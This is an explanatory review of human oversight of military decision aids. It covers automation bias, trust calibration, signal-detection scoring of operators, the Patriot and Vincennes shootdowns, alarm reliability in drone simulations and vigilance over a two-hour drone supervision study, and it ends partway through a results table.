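# Human oversight of military AI decision aids: automation bias and trust calibration in drone and surveillance simulations

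## What the operator is asked to do, and how good oversight is measured

A decision aid is software that recommends an action or raises an alert but leaves the decision to a person. Armed forces use decision aids to help people decide where to send a vehicle, which object in a video feed deserves a closer look and whether an approaching aircraft is a threat. They count on the person to notice when the aid is wrong and reject its advice. Since at least the early 1990s, psychologists have used simulators to test whether people can do this. In most of the experiments on drones and other military vehicles, students play the operator and the researchers set the aid's error rate in advance.

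*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) lists several tasks for military AI decision aids: identifying friendly and enemy forces, choosing routes, allocating supplies, collecting intelligence and setting priorities for medical care. Most military aids are still in development, but some, such as the American targeting system Maven, are in use in war.

### The job

An uninhabited vehicle is an aircraft, ground vehicle or boat with no one aboard that someone supervises from a distance. For one person to supervise several, software has to steer them and do much of the planning. The operator then mostly judges the software's proposals, such as a new route for one drone, a choice of vehicle for the next mission, or a possible target in a feed that nobody was watching at the time.

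*Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024) describes a representative laboratory version of this task. In each of 200 missions, 131 undergraduates saw a map with a search area and two vehicles. They had to choose the better vehicle based on travel time, fuel and the risk of discovery, using percentage weights that changed between missions and allowing for rain and other conditions along each path. An aid called the Recommender recommended one vehicle as Plan A. Participants had 25 seconds to accept it or choose Plan B, and a missing answer counted as an error. The Recommender was correct 75% of the time, a little above the 70% reliability past which people become more likely to use an aid.

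The screen showed participants everything they needed to check the advice, and they received feedback after every mission. Operators in the field rarely have either advantage. They also handle other tasks at the same time, which participants in this experiment did not.

Under management by consent, the system acts only if the operator approves, whereas under management by exception it acts unless the operator objects. These are the fifth and sixth levels of the ten-level scale of automation that Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank drew up in 1978, which runs from a person doing everything to a computer acting regardless of the person. If a distracted operator misses a prompt under consent, the action is delayed and an opportunity may be lost, but under exception the system carries out its plan even if the plan is wrong.

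Researchers often score the two arrangements alike. In the US Army Research Laboratory report *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014) count a suggestion as accepted whether the operator agrees to it or just doesn't override it. This makes counting easier, but it groups an operator who studied and approved the plan with one who never looked at it.

### Trust, and what people do with it

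Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, distinguish trust, which is an attitude, from use, which is a behaviour. They define trust as the expectation that an agent, human or machine, will help someone achieve a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Beliefs about an aid shape trust, trust shapes the intention to use the aid, and the intention leads to use if circumstances allow. For example, an operator may trust an aid but lack the time to engage it. Workload and self-confidence also affect the decision, so an overloaded operator may accept advice that they would doubt when less busy.

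Experimenters therefore measure trust and behaviour separately. They usually measure trust with a questionnaire; participants in the 2024 vehicle experiment rated six statements on a five-point scale. A common measure of behaviour is dependence, the share of an aid's recommendations that the operator accepts. Many papers call this "reliance", but researchers who study alarms use that word more narrowly, for doing nothing when no alert sounds, and call acting when an alert sounds "compliance". A guard who runs to the fence at every alarm but never glances at the camera between alarms is high in both. A faulty alarm can reduce one without affecting the other.

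Trust calibration is the match between how far an operator trusts an aid and how well the aid performs. Lee and See call it overtrust when trust exceeds the aid's capability and distrust when trust falls short. They also describe resolution, which is how finely a person's trust tracks differences in capability. If an aid is right 95% of the time over open ground and 55% of the time in towns, an operator who trusts it moderately everywhere may be well calibrated on average but trust it too little over open ground and too much in towns. Average calibration is therefore of little use to an operator who has to catch individual errors.

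Bad calibration leads to two kinds of mistake, which have been known as misuse and disuse since Parasuraman and Riley named them in 1997. Misuse is relying on automation too much, and disuse is neglecting or underusing it, commonly after too many false alarms. In experiments with a decision aid, misuse means accepting wrong advice and disuse means rejecting correct advice. Lee and See give an example of each from industry. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* followed a faulty navigation system for 24 hours until the ship ran aground, while operators in some paper mills rejected automatic controllers and lost much of the benefit. Parasuraman and Riley also described "abuse", in which designers and managers automate a function without regard for how this affects human performance, leaving the operator with whatever the machine does not do. Abuse can promote both misuse and disuse, so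 an operator's error may result from a design decision made years earlier.

Complacency and automation bias describe how misuse comes about. Complacency is checking an automated system less than its error rate and the stakes warrant. Nobody can check everything, so an operator who rarely inspects a nearly perfect aid on a trivial task is behaving sensibly. Automation bias is following an aid instead of checking the evidence. It produces errors of commission, when the operator acts on wrong advice, and errors of omission, when the operator misses a problem because the system raised no alert. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) recounts an early demonstration by Kathleen Mosier and colleagues in 1992. Pilots in a simulator faced an engine fire, and an automated checklist wrongly advised them to shut down the healthy engine. Three-quarters did so,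 even though cockpit instruments contradicted the advice. With a traditional checklist, a quarter made the same mistake.

Jovchevski and colleagues distinguish a weak form of automation bias, in which the operator never consults the contrary evidence, from a strong form, in which the operator sees it and follows the aid anyway. A display that draws attention to the evidence may help with the weak form but will do much less for the strong form. Both forms require contrary evidence that the operator could have consulted, so following wrong advice when no such evidence is available is an error but not automation bias.

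In the most influential review of these phenomena, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) concluded that complacency and automation bias overlap and that attention is central to both. Complacency appears when manual tasks compete with the automated one for the operator's attention. It affects experts as well as novices, and simple practice does not remove it. The review also concluded that neither training nor instructions could prevent automation bias. A 2017 synthesis by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, cited by Jovchevski and colleagues, later found automation bias in people who had only a single task, mainly in medical diagnosis, so the bias does not require a heavy workload.

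### Two shootdowns

Writers on military automation often illustrate misuse and disuse with two incidents in which American air defence crews fired on aircraft that posed no threat. Both incidents are more complicated than the usual summaries suggest.

On 22 March 2003, early in the Iraq war, a US Army Patriot missile battery destroyed a Royal Air Force Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. According to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), a symbol on the Patriot display indicated that an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar, was heading straight for the battery. The battery's crew sent an electronic query to check whether the object was friendly and got no answer. They had about a minute to decide, and they fired. Their training had taught them to "react quickly, engage early and to trust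 the Patriot system". If they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

The Patriot crew accepted a wrong classification, but the evidence that this was automation bias is thin, at least in the Tornado case. Jovchevski and colleagues treat the Patriot incidents as automation bias, and write that operators complied although they had noticed that some displays were incorrect. The British board of inquiry, however, described a crew with very little to check the classification against. The battery lacked the codes for one of the identification modes, its communications equipment was still in transit from the United States, and the Tornado's transponder most likely had a fault that the aircrew did not know about.

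Patriot was designed for conditions unlike those in Iraq. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, found that the system's operating protocol was largely automatic, which would have suited heavy missile attacks. In one month in Iraq, Patriot units engaged nine ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. With so many friendly aircraft in view of about 60 batteries, even a very rare misclassification was likely to happen eventually. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* argues that once the original assumptions failed, the soldiers were in no position to question the sensor readings. A Patriot battery also shot down a US Navy F/A-18, bringing the deaths among aircrew to three. CNAS (2017), a Washington think tank, attributes the two shootdowns to a complex mix of human and machine failures. The Defense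 Science Board recommended more operator involvement and control, supported by new software, displays and training.

Writers contrast Patriot with the downing of Iran Air Flight 655 on 3 July 1988. The cruiser USS *Vincennes*, while fighting Iranian gunboats, fired on the airliner because the ship's crew believed it was an F-14 fighter. All 290 people aboard died, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew*. The official record contradicts Kahn and colleagues' account, in which the ship's Aegis combat system correctly identified a civilian airliner and the crew rejected the identification. In an endorsement attached to the Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988), the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff wrote that Aegis could not identify types of aircraft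 and that nobody had ever advertised it as able to. The crew had to make that judgment, and one of them labelled the contact an F-14 after his console registered a military transponder code. The code may well have come from another aircraft, because the console kept querying the area around the airfield until someone moved the setting by hand.

The crew did disregard accurate data. The sensors correctly recorded that the aircraft was climbing, but in the last half-minute before the decision to fire, a crew member reported that it was descending. The investigators suspected stress, "task fixation and unconscious distortion of data", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Clears Vincennes’ Crew*. The Chairman doubted that the altitude report alone had settled the captain's decision. He also recommended exploring how the ship's large display could directly show whether a contact was ascending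 or descending. *Vincennes* is thus an example of people overriding correct machine output only if "output" means sensor readings. It is not disuse in the strict sense, because the crew had no correct advice to reject.

*Machine Failing* (2024) objects to treating either incident as mainly operator error, arguing that software choices by senior procurement officials and contractors contributed to both accidents, although human error also played a part. Even so, the two incidents show a difficulty in improving oversight. Training that simply made operators more sceptical or more trusting would have pushed one of the two crews in the wrong direction. More doubt about what the machine showed might have saved the Tornado, whereas the crew of *Vincennes* needed to take the machine's data more seriously.

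### Scoring the operator's decisions

An operator's decision to accept or reject an aid's recommendation has four possible outcomes. Their names come from signal detection theory, a mathematical account of how people tell a signal from noise. Here, correct advice is the signal.

| | Operator accepts | Operator rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **Advice is correct** | Hit | Miss (disuse) |
| **Advice is wrong** | False alarm (misuse) | Correct rejection |

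"False alarm" here means that the operator accepted wrong advice, not that an alert went off for no reason. When there are more than two options, Chen and colleagues add a fifth outcome, in which the operator rightly overrides a wrong suggestion but then picks another wrong option.

Two proportions summarise the table. The hit rate, H, is the share of correct advice that the operator accepts. F is the share of wrong advice that the operator accepts, and the correct rejection rate is 1 − F. From H and F researchers calculate two further numbers:

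d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a proportion into a distance from the middle of a normal (bell-shaped) curve, measured in standard deviations. It gives 0 for a proportion of 0.5, about 1 for 0.84 and about −1 for 0.16. The underlying idea is that each recommendation gives the operator an impression of how sound it is. Correct advice makes a better impression on average, but impressions of correct and wrong advice overlap, and the operator accepts any recommendation whose impression passes a threshold. Sensitivity, d′, is the distance between the two averages, so it measures how well the operator tells correct advice from wrong. Response bias, c, is the position of the threshold. A negative c means the operator leans towards agreeing.

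Suppose an operator accepts 85% of an aid's correct advice (H = 0.85) and 40% of its wrong advice (F = 0.40). The z values are about 1.04 and −0.25, which give a d′ of about 1.29 and a c of about −0.39. The operator has a moderate ability to tell correct advice from wrong, with some lean towards agreement. If a better display raises H to 0.92 and leaves F at 0.40, d′ rises to about 1.66 and c moves to about −0.58. The operator is now considerably more skilled by the usual measure, d′, but still accepts 40% of the aid's wrong advice.

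The operator's d′ has improved, but they only accept more good advice and catch no more errors than before. If their lean had stayed at −0.39 with the new sensitivity, H would be about 0.89 and F about 0.33, and they would catch 67% of the errors instead of 60%. The undergraduates in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* behaved much like this operator. When the display showed more of the aid's reasoning, their hit rate and d′ rose and they leaned further towards agreement, but their correct rejection rate did not change. Reporting only d′ can therefore make people seem better at catching errors than they are.

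The number of wrong recommendations also limits how precisely an experiment can measure error-catching. In that study, each block of 100 missions contained only 25 wrong recommendations, so a single decision changes a participant's correct rejection rate by four percentage points. A rate also can't be converted to a finite z score if it is 0 or 1, as happens when a participant catches every error. The study used the usual correction, which replaces 0 with 0.5/n and 1 with (n − 0.5)/n, where n is the number of trials of that kind.

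### Why matching acceptance to reliability is not enough

An operator who accepts 75% of the advice from a 75% reliable aid can still oversee it poorly, even though the acceptance rate matches the aid's reliability. Suppose there are two options, one of them right, and the operator accepts advice at random. The operator is correct when accepting good advice (0.75 × 0.75 = 0.5625) and when rejecting bad advice (0.25 × 0.25 = 0.0625), which adds up to 62.5% of decisions. Accepting all the advice would be correct 75% of the time, so the random operator does worse than having no overseer.

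| Operator, with a 75% reliable aid | Advice accepted | Errors caught | Decisions correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts 75% at random | 75% | 25% | 62.5% |
| Accepts everything | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| H = 0.85, F = 0.40 | 73.8% | 60% | 78.8% |
| H = 0.92, F = 0.40 | 79% | 60% | 84% |

The operator with H = 0.85 accepts nearly the same share of the advice as the random one but is right far more often, only because the two accept different recommendations. Lee and See's notion of resolution captures this difference, but an overall match does not.

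The share of correct decisions is also a flawed measure of oversight, because operators can raise it by deferring to the aid. With a d′ of 1.29 and this aid, the threshold that yields the most correct decisions is a c of about −0.85, a much stronger lean towards agreement than in the example. An operator who adopted it would be right about 80% of the time but would catch only 42% of the aid's errors. This threshold is best if all mistakes count equally, because three in four recommendations are correct. In military work, however, some mistakes often do more harm than others. If accepting wrong advice does three times the harm of rejecting correct advice, the best c is zero, and the same operator should catch 74% of the errors while rejecting 26% of the good advice. Whether a lean towards agreement is a fault therefore depends on how often the aid is wrong and how much harm its errors do.

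All of these measures also require a known right answer. Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, object that studies typically infer trust calibration from how often people follow the advice, and that the concept makes sense only for well-defined problems with a known solution. In a simulation, the researchers write the solution in advance. A commander weighing a strike may not even have a full list of the options, and whether the recommendation was correct can remain in dispute afterwards. The objection does not undermine the experiments on their own terms, but it limits how far a hit rate from a two-option task can be taken as evidence of good judgment in the field.

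### What the display can show

An obvious way to help operators tell good advice from bad in each case is to show them how the aid arrived at it. Transparency is how much the display shows of an aid's goals, reasoning and expected outcomes. Most of the military experiments describe it using the Situation awareness-based Agent Transparency model. Chen and colleagues based the model on Mica Endsley's account of how people keep track of a changing situation, in which they perceive its elements, understand what these mean together and project what will happen next. The model applies the same three steps to the aid.

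At level 1, the display shows the aid's current state, its goals and the action it proposes. Level 2 adds the reasoning and constraints behind the proposal. Level 3 adds the projected outcome, including the likelihood of success and the uncertainty in the projection. For a drone's route, level 1 might be the line on the map, level 2 an explanation that the route avoids a storm, and level 3 an arrival time with a margin of error. The levels need not build on one another. An operator in a hurry may do well enough with the proposed action and its projected outcome, without the reasoning.

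In the vehicle-selection experiment, the fuller display included bar charts of the Recommender's score for each vehicle, with a symbol above the bar for every environmental condition included in the calculation. If the Recommender had left out the rain on a route, the rain symbol was missing, and a participant could find the mistake by comparing the chart with the map, without redoing the whole calculation. Transparency adds this comparison to the operator's work, and Chen and colleagues expected workload to rise with the amount of information on the screen unless good graphics or ready-made projections offset it.

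They predicted that a transparent display would lead operators to accept correct advice more often and also reject wrong advice more often, so an experiment has to report both rates to test the prediction. They were explicit that transparency should not be expected simply to raise trust, because an operator who sees more of an unreliable aid ought to trust it less.

Confidence information is the aid's own estimate of how likely a particular piece of advice is to be correct. It overlaps with level 3, but *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* treats it separately because a statement such as "highly confident" gives the operator a probability without showing how the aid reached its answer. Confidence information can help an operator decide when to check advice more closely, but the operator still has to examine the evidence to find out what is wrong.

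## False alarms and missed warnings in drone surveillance

A display that explains an aid's reasoning helps operators only when they look at it. An operator who is flying a drone and searching the ground usually relies on an alarm to monitor other readings, such as the health of the drone's systems, and checks them only when it sounds. The alarm can sound when nothing is wrong (a false alarm) or stay silent when something is (a miss).

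Designers can lower an alarm's threshold to catch more real failures, but this also produces more false alarms. Most choose a low threshold, presumably because an unnecessary check seems less harmful than an undetected failure.

Joachim Meyer, who studies how people respond to warnings, argued in 2001 and 2004 that false alarms and misses should damage different behaviours. After many false alarms, compliance should fall, because operators learn that an alert may mean nothing and respond late or not at all. Reliance, which is trusting that all is well while the alarm is silent, should not fall, because an alarm that sounds too readily is unlikely to miss a real failure. After many misses, operators can no longer trust the silence, so they have to keep checking the gauges and have less attention for other work. They should still respond to alerts at once, because a miss-prone alarm is nearly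 always right when it sounds. If Meyer is right, false alarms harm the task that the alarm supports, while misses harm the operator's other tasks.

### The Illinois drone simulation

Stephen Dixon, Christopher Wickens and colleagues at the University of Illinois tested this idea in a series of drone simulations, starting with the two experiments in *Automation reliability in unmanned aerial vehicle control* (2006). *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights* (2005) repeated part of that work and added eye tracking to record where the operators' attention went.

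Thirty-nine student pilots each flew ten mission legs, the first for practice. On every leg, the pilot steered the drone to a target, circled it and answered a question about it, such as which weapons stood on the south side of a building. On the way, the pilot searched the ground for small camouflaged targets and watched gauges for system failures. Ten failures occurred in all, each lasting 30 seconds.

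One group of pilots had no alarm and another had a perfect one. The other two groups had alarms that the researchers rated 60% reliable, because each alarm made four errors over the ten failures. One group's alarm gave three false alarms and missed one failure, while the other's gave one false alarm and missed three. These pilots knew which kind of error to expect but not how often it would occur.

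| | No alarm | Perfect alarm | Prone to false alarms | Prone to misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failures detected, pilot busy | 92% | 100% | 42% | 58% |
| Time to respond to a failure, pilot busy | 11.5 s | 4.8 s | 23.3 s | 14.8 s |
| Time from alert to first look at the gauges, pilot busy | 19 s (from the failure) | 4.5 s | 16 s | 4 s |
| Share of gaze on the gauges, pilot not busy | 13.0% | 5.7% | 11.3% | 18.6% |
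| Share of gaze on the view of the ground, pilot not busy | 50.0% | 58.7% | 56.4% | 45.5% |
| Camouflaged targets spotted, pilot not busy | 89% | 82% | 75% | 61% |

The groups differed most when a failure occurred while the pilot was inspecting a target. In those cases, pilots with the alarm prone to false alarms detected 42% of failures, less than half the rate of pilots with no alarm, even though the alarm signaled nearly all of them. They took 16 seconds to look at the gauges after an alert. Once they looked, they took about seven seconds longer to respond than pilots with a perfect alarm. Wickens and colleagues interpret the extra seconds as time spent checking that the alert was real.

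When the miss-prone alarm went off, pilots looked at the gauges within four seconds, as fast as with a perfect alarm. Between alerts, these pilots watched the gauges more and the ground less than pilots with no alarm did. Even so, when busy they detected far fewer failures than pilots with no alarm. They also spotted the fewest camouflaged targets, though the differences between groups on that task could be due to chance. In every group, pilots protected their main job of flying to the target and reporting on it, which hardly suffered.

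These percentages are rough, because the test statistics imply that most of the analyses included only about 30 pilots, seven or eight per group, and each pilot faced at most ten failures. Meyer's account also does not predict one of the eye-tracking results. Pilots with an alarm prone to false alarms looked at the gauges about twice as much as those with a perfect alarm, and about as much as those with no alarm. Their alarm seldom missed a failure, so they could safely have ignored the gauges while it was silent.

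### Evidence that false alarms damage both behaviours

Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, followed up this result with a simpler task and aids that made many more errors. Thirty-two students used a joystick to keep a drifting target centred while they monitored a gauge that took some mental arithmetic to read. A failure occurred in half of the 80 trials. The false-alarm-prone aid announced all 40 failures but also sounded in 32 of the 40 trials without one. The miss-prone aid never gave a false alarm but announced only 8 of the 40 failures. Both aids were right in 60% of trials.

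The researchers measured reliance using tracking errors from the first seconds of each trial, before any failure or alert. Students with the false-alarm-prone aid had no reason to look at the gauge during this time, because their aid never missed a failure. Yet their average tracking error was 243, compared with 182 for the miss-prone group and between about 100 and 130 for students with a perfect aid or none. The gap between the two faulty aids could be due to chance, but students with the false-alarm-prone aid clearly tracked worse than those with a perfect one, because they had stopped relying on their aid's silence.

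Compliance followed Meyer's prediction. Students using the false-alarm-prone aid took 1.69 seconds to respond to a true alert, compared with 0.37 seconds for those using the miss-prone aid and 0.41 for those using the perfect one. The false-alarm group was also worse at telling failures from normal readings, with a d′ of 2.04, compared with 2.61 for the miss-prone group and 3.03 for students with no aid.

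Students with the miss-prone aid caught 95% of the failures it missed, while those with the false-alarm-prone aid wrongly agreed with 35% of its false alarms. Frequent false alarms had therefore made students slower without making them reliably sceptical of the aid.

Dixon and colleagues suggest several reasons why false alarms might lower reliance. Frequent alerts, true or false, interrupt people. Operators may also glance at the gauge before an alert so they can judge it faster, although the slow responses count against this. Dixon and colleagues also suggest salience, the explanation that later work took up. People notice a false alarm as soon as they check it, whereas they may discover a miss late or never. If false alarms are more conspicuous, operators may conclude from them that the whole system is faulty and distrust it even when it gives no alert.

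In a drone experiment reported in *Automation error bias, trust, and dependence behaviors*, Jackson, Sato and colleagues (2026) gave 68 participants a collision-avoidance aid that was prone either to false alarms or to misses, and made the two kinds of error equally noticeable. Trust fell by similar amounts with both aids, but participants complied more with the miss-prone aid and relied more on the false-alarm-prone one.

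This supports the central part of Meyer's account and makes salience an unlikely explanation for the basic split between compliance and reliance. It is also consistent with *Factors that affect trust and reliance on an automated aid*, which found distinct patterns of behaviour for each error type with a collision-avoidance aid on a simulated farm vehicle. Reliance was higher with false alarms than with misses, but false alarms could still lower it compared with a perfect aid. The Illinois finding that false alarms damage both behaviours could therefore still hold, with salience as part of the cause.

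The 2026 result also shows that a trust questionnaire may not predict much about what operators will do, since two groups with equally reduced trust made opposite adjustments. Patton and Wickens (2024), in *The relationship of trust and dependence*, reviewed studies that measured both and found that the correlation between them across people was quite low, so people who trust an aid more do not necessarily depend on it more.

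False alarms are not always worse than misses. In *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, a study of cockpit traffic alerts, a system with four false alarms for every miss improved both accuracy and performance on a concurrent task, while miss-prone systems appeared to hurt performance. The Illinois results alone therefore don't show that a higher alert threshold is better.

### Where the 70% threshold comes from

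In 2007, Wickens and Dixon combined results from many experiments to estimate how reliable an aid must be to be worth having. Their estimate, about 70%, is now a common benchmark for designers and experimenters. Below that level, people with the aid are more likely to perform worse than people without it. The figure does not directly measure whether people choose to use the aid.

Rein, Masalonis and colleagues (2012), in *Separation Management*, a report for the US Federal Aviation Administration, describe how Wickens and Dixon arrived at the figure. They count 16 eligible studies, in which people could see the raw data, knew that the aid was imperfect, and could be compared with people who had no aid. The studies yielded 35 comparisons. Wickens and Dixon scored a comparison 1 if performance was significantly better with the aid, −1 if it was significantly worse and 0 if there was no significant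 difference, with a few scores of 2 or −2 where studies tested several levels of reliability. They then fitted a straight line to the scores. It crossed zero at a reliability of 0.70 (95% confidence interval 0.63 to 0.77).

This method discards much of the data, because a large difference in a small study can score 0. Rein and colleagues repeated the analysis using the size of each difference, with 34 comparisons from 12 studies. They found a similar threshold, 0.65, but a much wider interval, from 0.39 to 0.72. Reliability accounted for only about a quarter of the variation in how much the aids helped.

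More troubling, only two of the 12 studies found that an aid made average performance worse, and both were Illinois studies with very similar tasks. Without them, the line would never cross zero, so there would be no threshold. The 70% figure therefore depends heavily on the Illinois results and cannot independently confirm them.

Workload is one reason other studies might give a different answer. In the comparisons that Rein and colleagues list, average performance improved with the aid whenever the aided task was people's only task. None of those aids was less than 67% reliable, though, so the comparisons cannot separate the effect of workload from that of reliability. The drone simulation provides better evidence because its pilots used the same alarms whether or not they were busy. When they were not busy and had time to check, every group caught all the failures, and pilots with the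 60% reliable alarms, which had slowed busy pilots down, responded in about three seconds, compared with seven for those with no alarm.

The threshold also depends on how well people do unaided. Busy pilots caught 92% of failures with no alarm, so a 60% reliable alarm could improve their performance only slightly but could worsen it a lot. An operator who could find only a third of the targets alone might gain from an equally unreliable aid. A threshold stated as a single percentage reflects neither unaided performance nor the kind of errors the aid makes. One detection aid in the re-analysis, from a 2003 study by Hitchcock and colleagues, was 95% reliable even though it caught only 40% of the signals, because signals were rare.

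### Why most alarms can be false

The rarity of threats matters even more for the alarms themselves. *Not all information is equal* (Du, Huang and Yang, 2019) describes an airport scanner that is right 95% of the time, whether or not there is a threat. Suppose a detector with the same accuracy screens 10,000 drone images, of which 100 (1%) contain a threat.

| | Threat | No threat | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
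| Alarm | 95 | 495 | 590 |
| Silence | 5 | 9,405 | 9,410 |

The detector catches 95 of the 100 threats, but it also sounds for 5% of the 9,900 harmless images, which makes 495 false alarms. Only 95 of its 590 alarms, about 16%, are real. The detector is still 95% reliable by the measure used in the 2007 synthesis, far above the threshold. A detector that never sounded would be 99% reliable by the same measure, because it would be right about all 9,900 harmless images.

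Whether an operator should respond to such alarms depends on how long a check takes and how much harm a missed threat does. An operator has to make 590/95, or about 6.2, checks on average to find one threat. If missing a threat does more harm than losing the time for those checks, as it usually would in a war zone, every alarm is worth checking as long as there is time. Otherwise, the operator does better to ignore the alarms. At 20 seconds each, 590 checks take more than three hours. An operator with half that time has to leave half the alarms unchecked and, if all alarms look the same, will miss about half the threats that the detector found. Ignoring some alarms is then a sensible response to a shortage of time, although it looks like disuse in the records.

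The table also shows why it is usually reasonable for operators to rely on the detector when it raises no alarm. Only 5 of the 9,410 images without an alarm contain a threat, or about one in 1,900, so checking them all would rarely be worthwhile. However, operators who don't check these images won't catch the threats the detector misses.

When operators cannot tell one alarm from another, the best policy is to treat them all the same way, by checking, accepting or ignoring every one. Schuler and Yang, in *Adapting to Imperfect Automation*, found that people move towards such uniform policies. Their 41 students tracked a drifting target and looked for people in photographs from a simulated drone, but could see only one task at a time. A detector helped with the search, and was right 70% of the time when it raised an alarm and 84% of the time when it stayed silent. Over 100 trials, the share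 of alarms that students reported as threats without checking rose from 29% to 54%. Most students were far from this average in the last quarter of the trials, when 16 accepted more than 90% of alarms unchecked and 15 accepted fewer than 10%.

Schuler and Yang call low acceptance "extreme disuse", but their measure counts only unchecked responses, so a student who carefully checked every alarm would score the same as one who ignored them all. High acceptance is easier to interpret, because students who accepted nearly everything without checking had no way of catching a false alarm. They reached this point within 100 ten-second trials. Meanwhile, the students used the detector to free up attention for tracking, and the group's tracking scores rose while its scores for finding threats stayed flat.

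### Telling operators which alarms to take seriously

Operators could divide their time better if they knew how likely an alarm was to be real. Du, Huang and Yang tested which figures help them most, using the same kind of drone task with 60 students. The detector was 74% reliable in one block of trials and 90% reliable in the other. One group was told this overall figure. Another was told the predictive values, which are the chance that an alarm was real and the chance that there was no threat when the detector stayed silent. The remaining students were told how often the detector caught threats and how often it correctly stayed silent, and would have had to work out the predictive values themselves.

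The reliability figures students were given changed how they responded when the detector gave no alarm. When the 74% reliable detector was silent, there was no threat 92% of the time. Students who knew this relied on the silence without checking in 84% of cases, compared with 47% for those who knew only the overall reliability and 38% for those who knew the detector's catch rates. This last group also had the lowest tracking scores, because they kept leaving the tracking display to look for threats. Compliance, trust and accuracy in finding threats did not differ significantly between the groups. Some students said they found the tracking task boring and preferred to check the images, so boredom may explain part of what looks like poor calibration.

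Predictive values describe alarms in general, so operators cannot use them to decide which alarm to check first. Graded alarms, also called likelihood alarms, help operators decide by using two or more levels, such as "warning" for a probable threat and "caution" for a possible one. These levels are similar to the confidence level an aid can attach to a recommendation.

The detector in the worked example could sort its 590 alarms this way without any new sensors. Signal detection theory usually assumes that a detector's readings for threats and for harmless images follow bell curves of equal width. Under that assumption, if the threshold for a "warning" is set so that 70 of the threats reach it, only about 28 harmless images will. The operator then receives 98 warnings, of which 71% are real, and 492 cautions, of which 5% are real. With time for only 100 checks, the operator could find about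 70 threats by checking the warnings first, compared with about 16 by checking alarms at random. However, the other 25 threats would be labeled as cautions, so the operator might put off checking them.

Drone experiments offer some support for graded alarms, mostly in how people feel about them. In *Evaluating Effects of User Experience and System Transparency on Trust in Automation*, Yang, Unhelkar and colleagues (2017) measured trust repeatedly while participants used a threat detector. They concluded that a more transparent system may reduce the "cry wolf" effect, in which repeated false alarms lead people to reject an alarm system. Participants supervised four drones with detectors that were 70%, 80% or 90% reliable while also doing a tracking task, according to *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming* (2020), which reuses the data. In other experiments that Du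 and colleagues review, people generally trusted and followed the alerts marked as more likely to be real. In a 2017 study by Fletcher and colleagues, however, rings showing the likelihood of a target on a simulated sonar display did not make people better overall at telling targets from noise.

Threats were also far more common in these laboratory tasks than they would be on most patrols. Du and colleagues included a threat in 30% of trials, and more than half of the alarms were real even with their poorer detector. If threats were as rare as in the worked example, predictive values and graded alarms could save operators much more time. But operators would also have to keep taking alarms seriously as they grew tired, through hours in which almost none were real.

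## Two hours supervising four drones: attention and automated routing

Vigilance is the ability to stay focused and alert for a long time. *Vigilance* (See, 2014), a review of the research and its lessons for sentry duty, reports that people first noticed in combat how hard it is to sustain attention. In laboratory monitoring tasks, people usually begin to miss more signals within the first 20 to 30 minutes. This decline, called the vigilance decrement, tends to be larger when the signals are hard to make out.

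A person supervising several drones has more varied work than someone watching a screen for blips, so their attention might decline later or not at all. Automation makes this harder to predict, because software that flies the drones and plans their routes frees the operator for other jobs but can also leave them with little to do except watch.

In 2019, researchers at the University of Central Florida and the US Air Force Research Laboratory published an experiment long enough to test this. In it, 131 psychology undergraduates, with an average age of about 20, supervised four simulated drones for two hours.

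### The students' job

After about an hour of training, each student ran a single mission. Software assigned the drones to targets and rerouted them when necessary, making 20 assignments and 20 route changes without an error. The students could follow the drones on a map but had no input into these decisions.

The students' main task was to judge the images the drones sent back. The images were of two kinds with equal priority, and each student received 60 of each over the two hours.

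In the tank task, the student saw a photograph of terrain with between two and seven tanks on it. Enemy and friendly tanks differed only slightly, in dimensions and gun barrel length. The aid drew red boxes around the tanks it classified as hostile and recommended whether to authorise a strike. The student had to check that the boxes were on the right tanks and then confirm the recommendation or choose the opposite. Each image disappeared after 20 seconds if the student had not dealt with it.

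The symbol-counting task was less visually demanding. The student had to count the diamonds among 19 to 26 green symbols on a map, ignoring the squares, circles and triangles. The aid highlighted one of eight possible answers, and the student had 30 seconds to confirm or change it. Both tasks used management by consent, so the aid's answer took effect only if the student confirmed it.

The students also clicked on unidentified aircraft, compared pairs of digits, answered radio and chat messages and responded to warning lights. All of this came to about two events a minute. The researchers kept the pace slow to produce the fatigue that comes from having too little to do.

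The aid was right 60% of the time in both image tasks for 64 students, and 86.7% of the time for the other 67. That is 24 wrong recommendations per 60-image task for the first group and 8 for the second. The researchers chose these rates to fall on either side of the 70% threshold.

### Accuracy over the two hours

The researchers divided the session into eight blocks of 15 minutes and compared accuracy in each block with accuracy in the first. The table gives each change as an effect size (d), measured in standard deviations. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. A negative number means students were less accurate than in the first block, and an asterisk marks a statistically significant change.

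| Minutes | Tanks, 60% aid | Tanks, 86.7% aid | Symbols, 60% aid | Symbols, 86.7% aid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15–30 | −0.29 | −0.79* | −0.95* | −0.49* |
| 30–45 | 0.05 | −0.01 | −0.28 | 0.37* |
| 45–60 | −0.62* | −0.09 | −1.05* | −0.81* |
| 60–75 | −0.53* | −0.47* | −0.40* | −0.07 |
| 75–90 | −1.04* | −1.02* | −0.10 | 0.20 |
| 90–105 | −1.99* | −0.37 | −0.39* | 0.18 |
| 105–120 | 0.17 | 0.12 | 0.11 | 0.28* |

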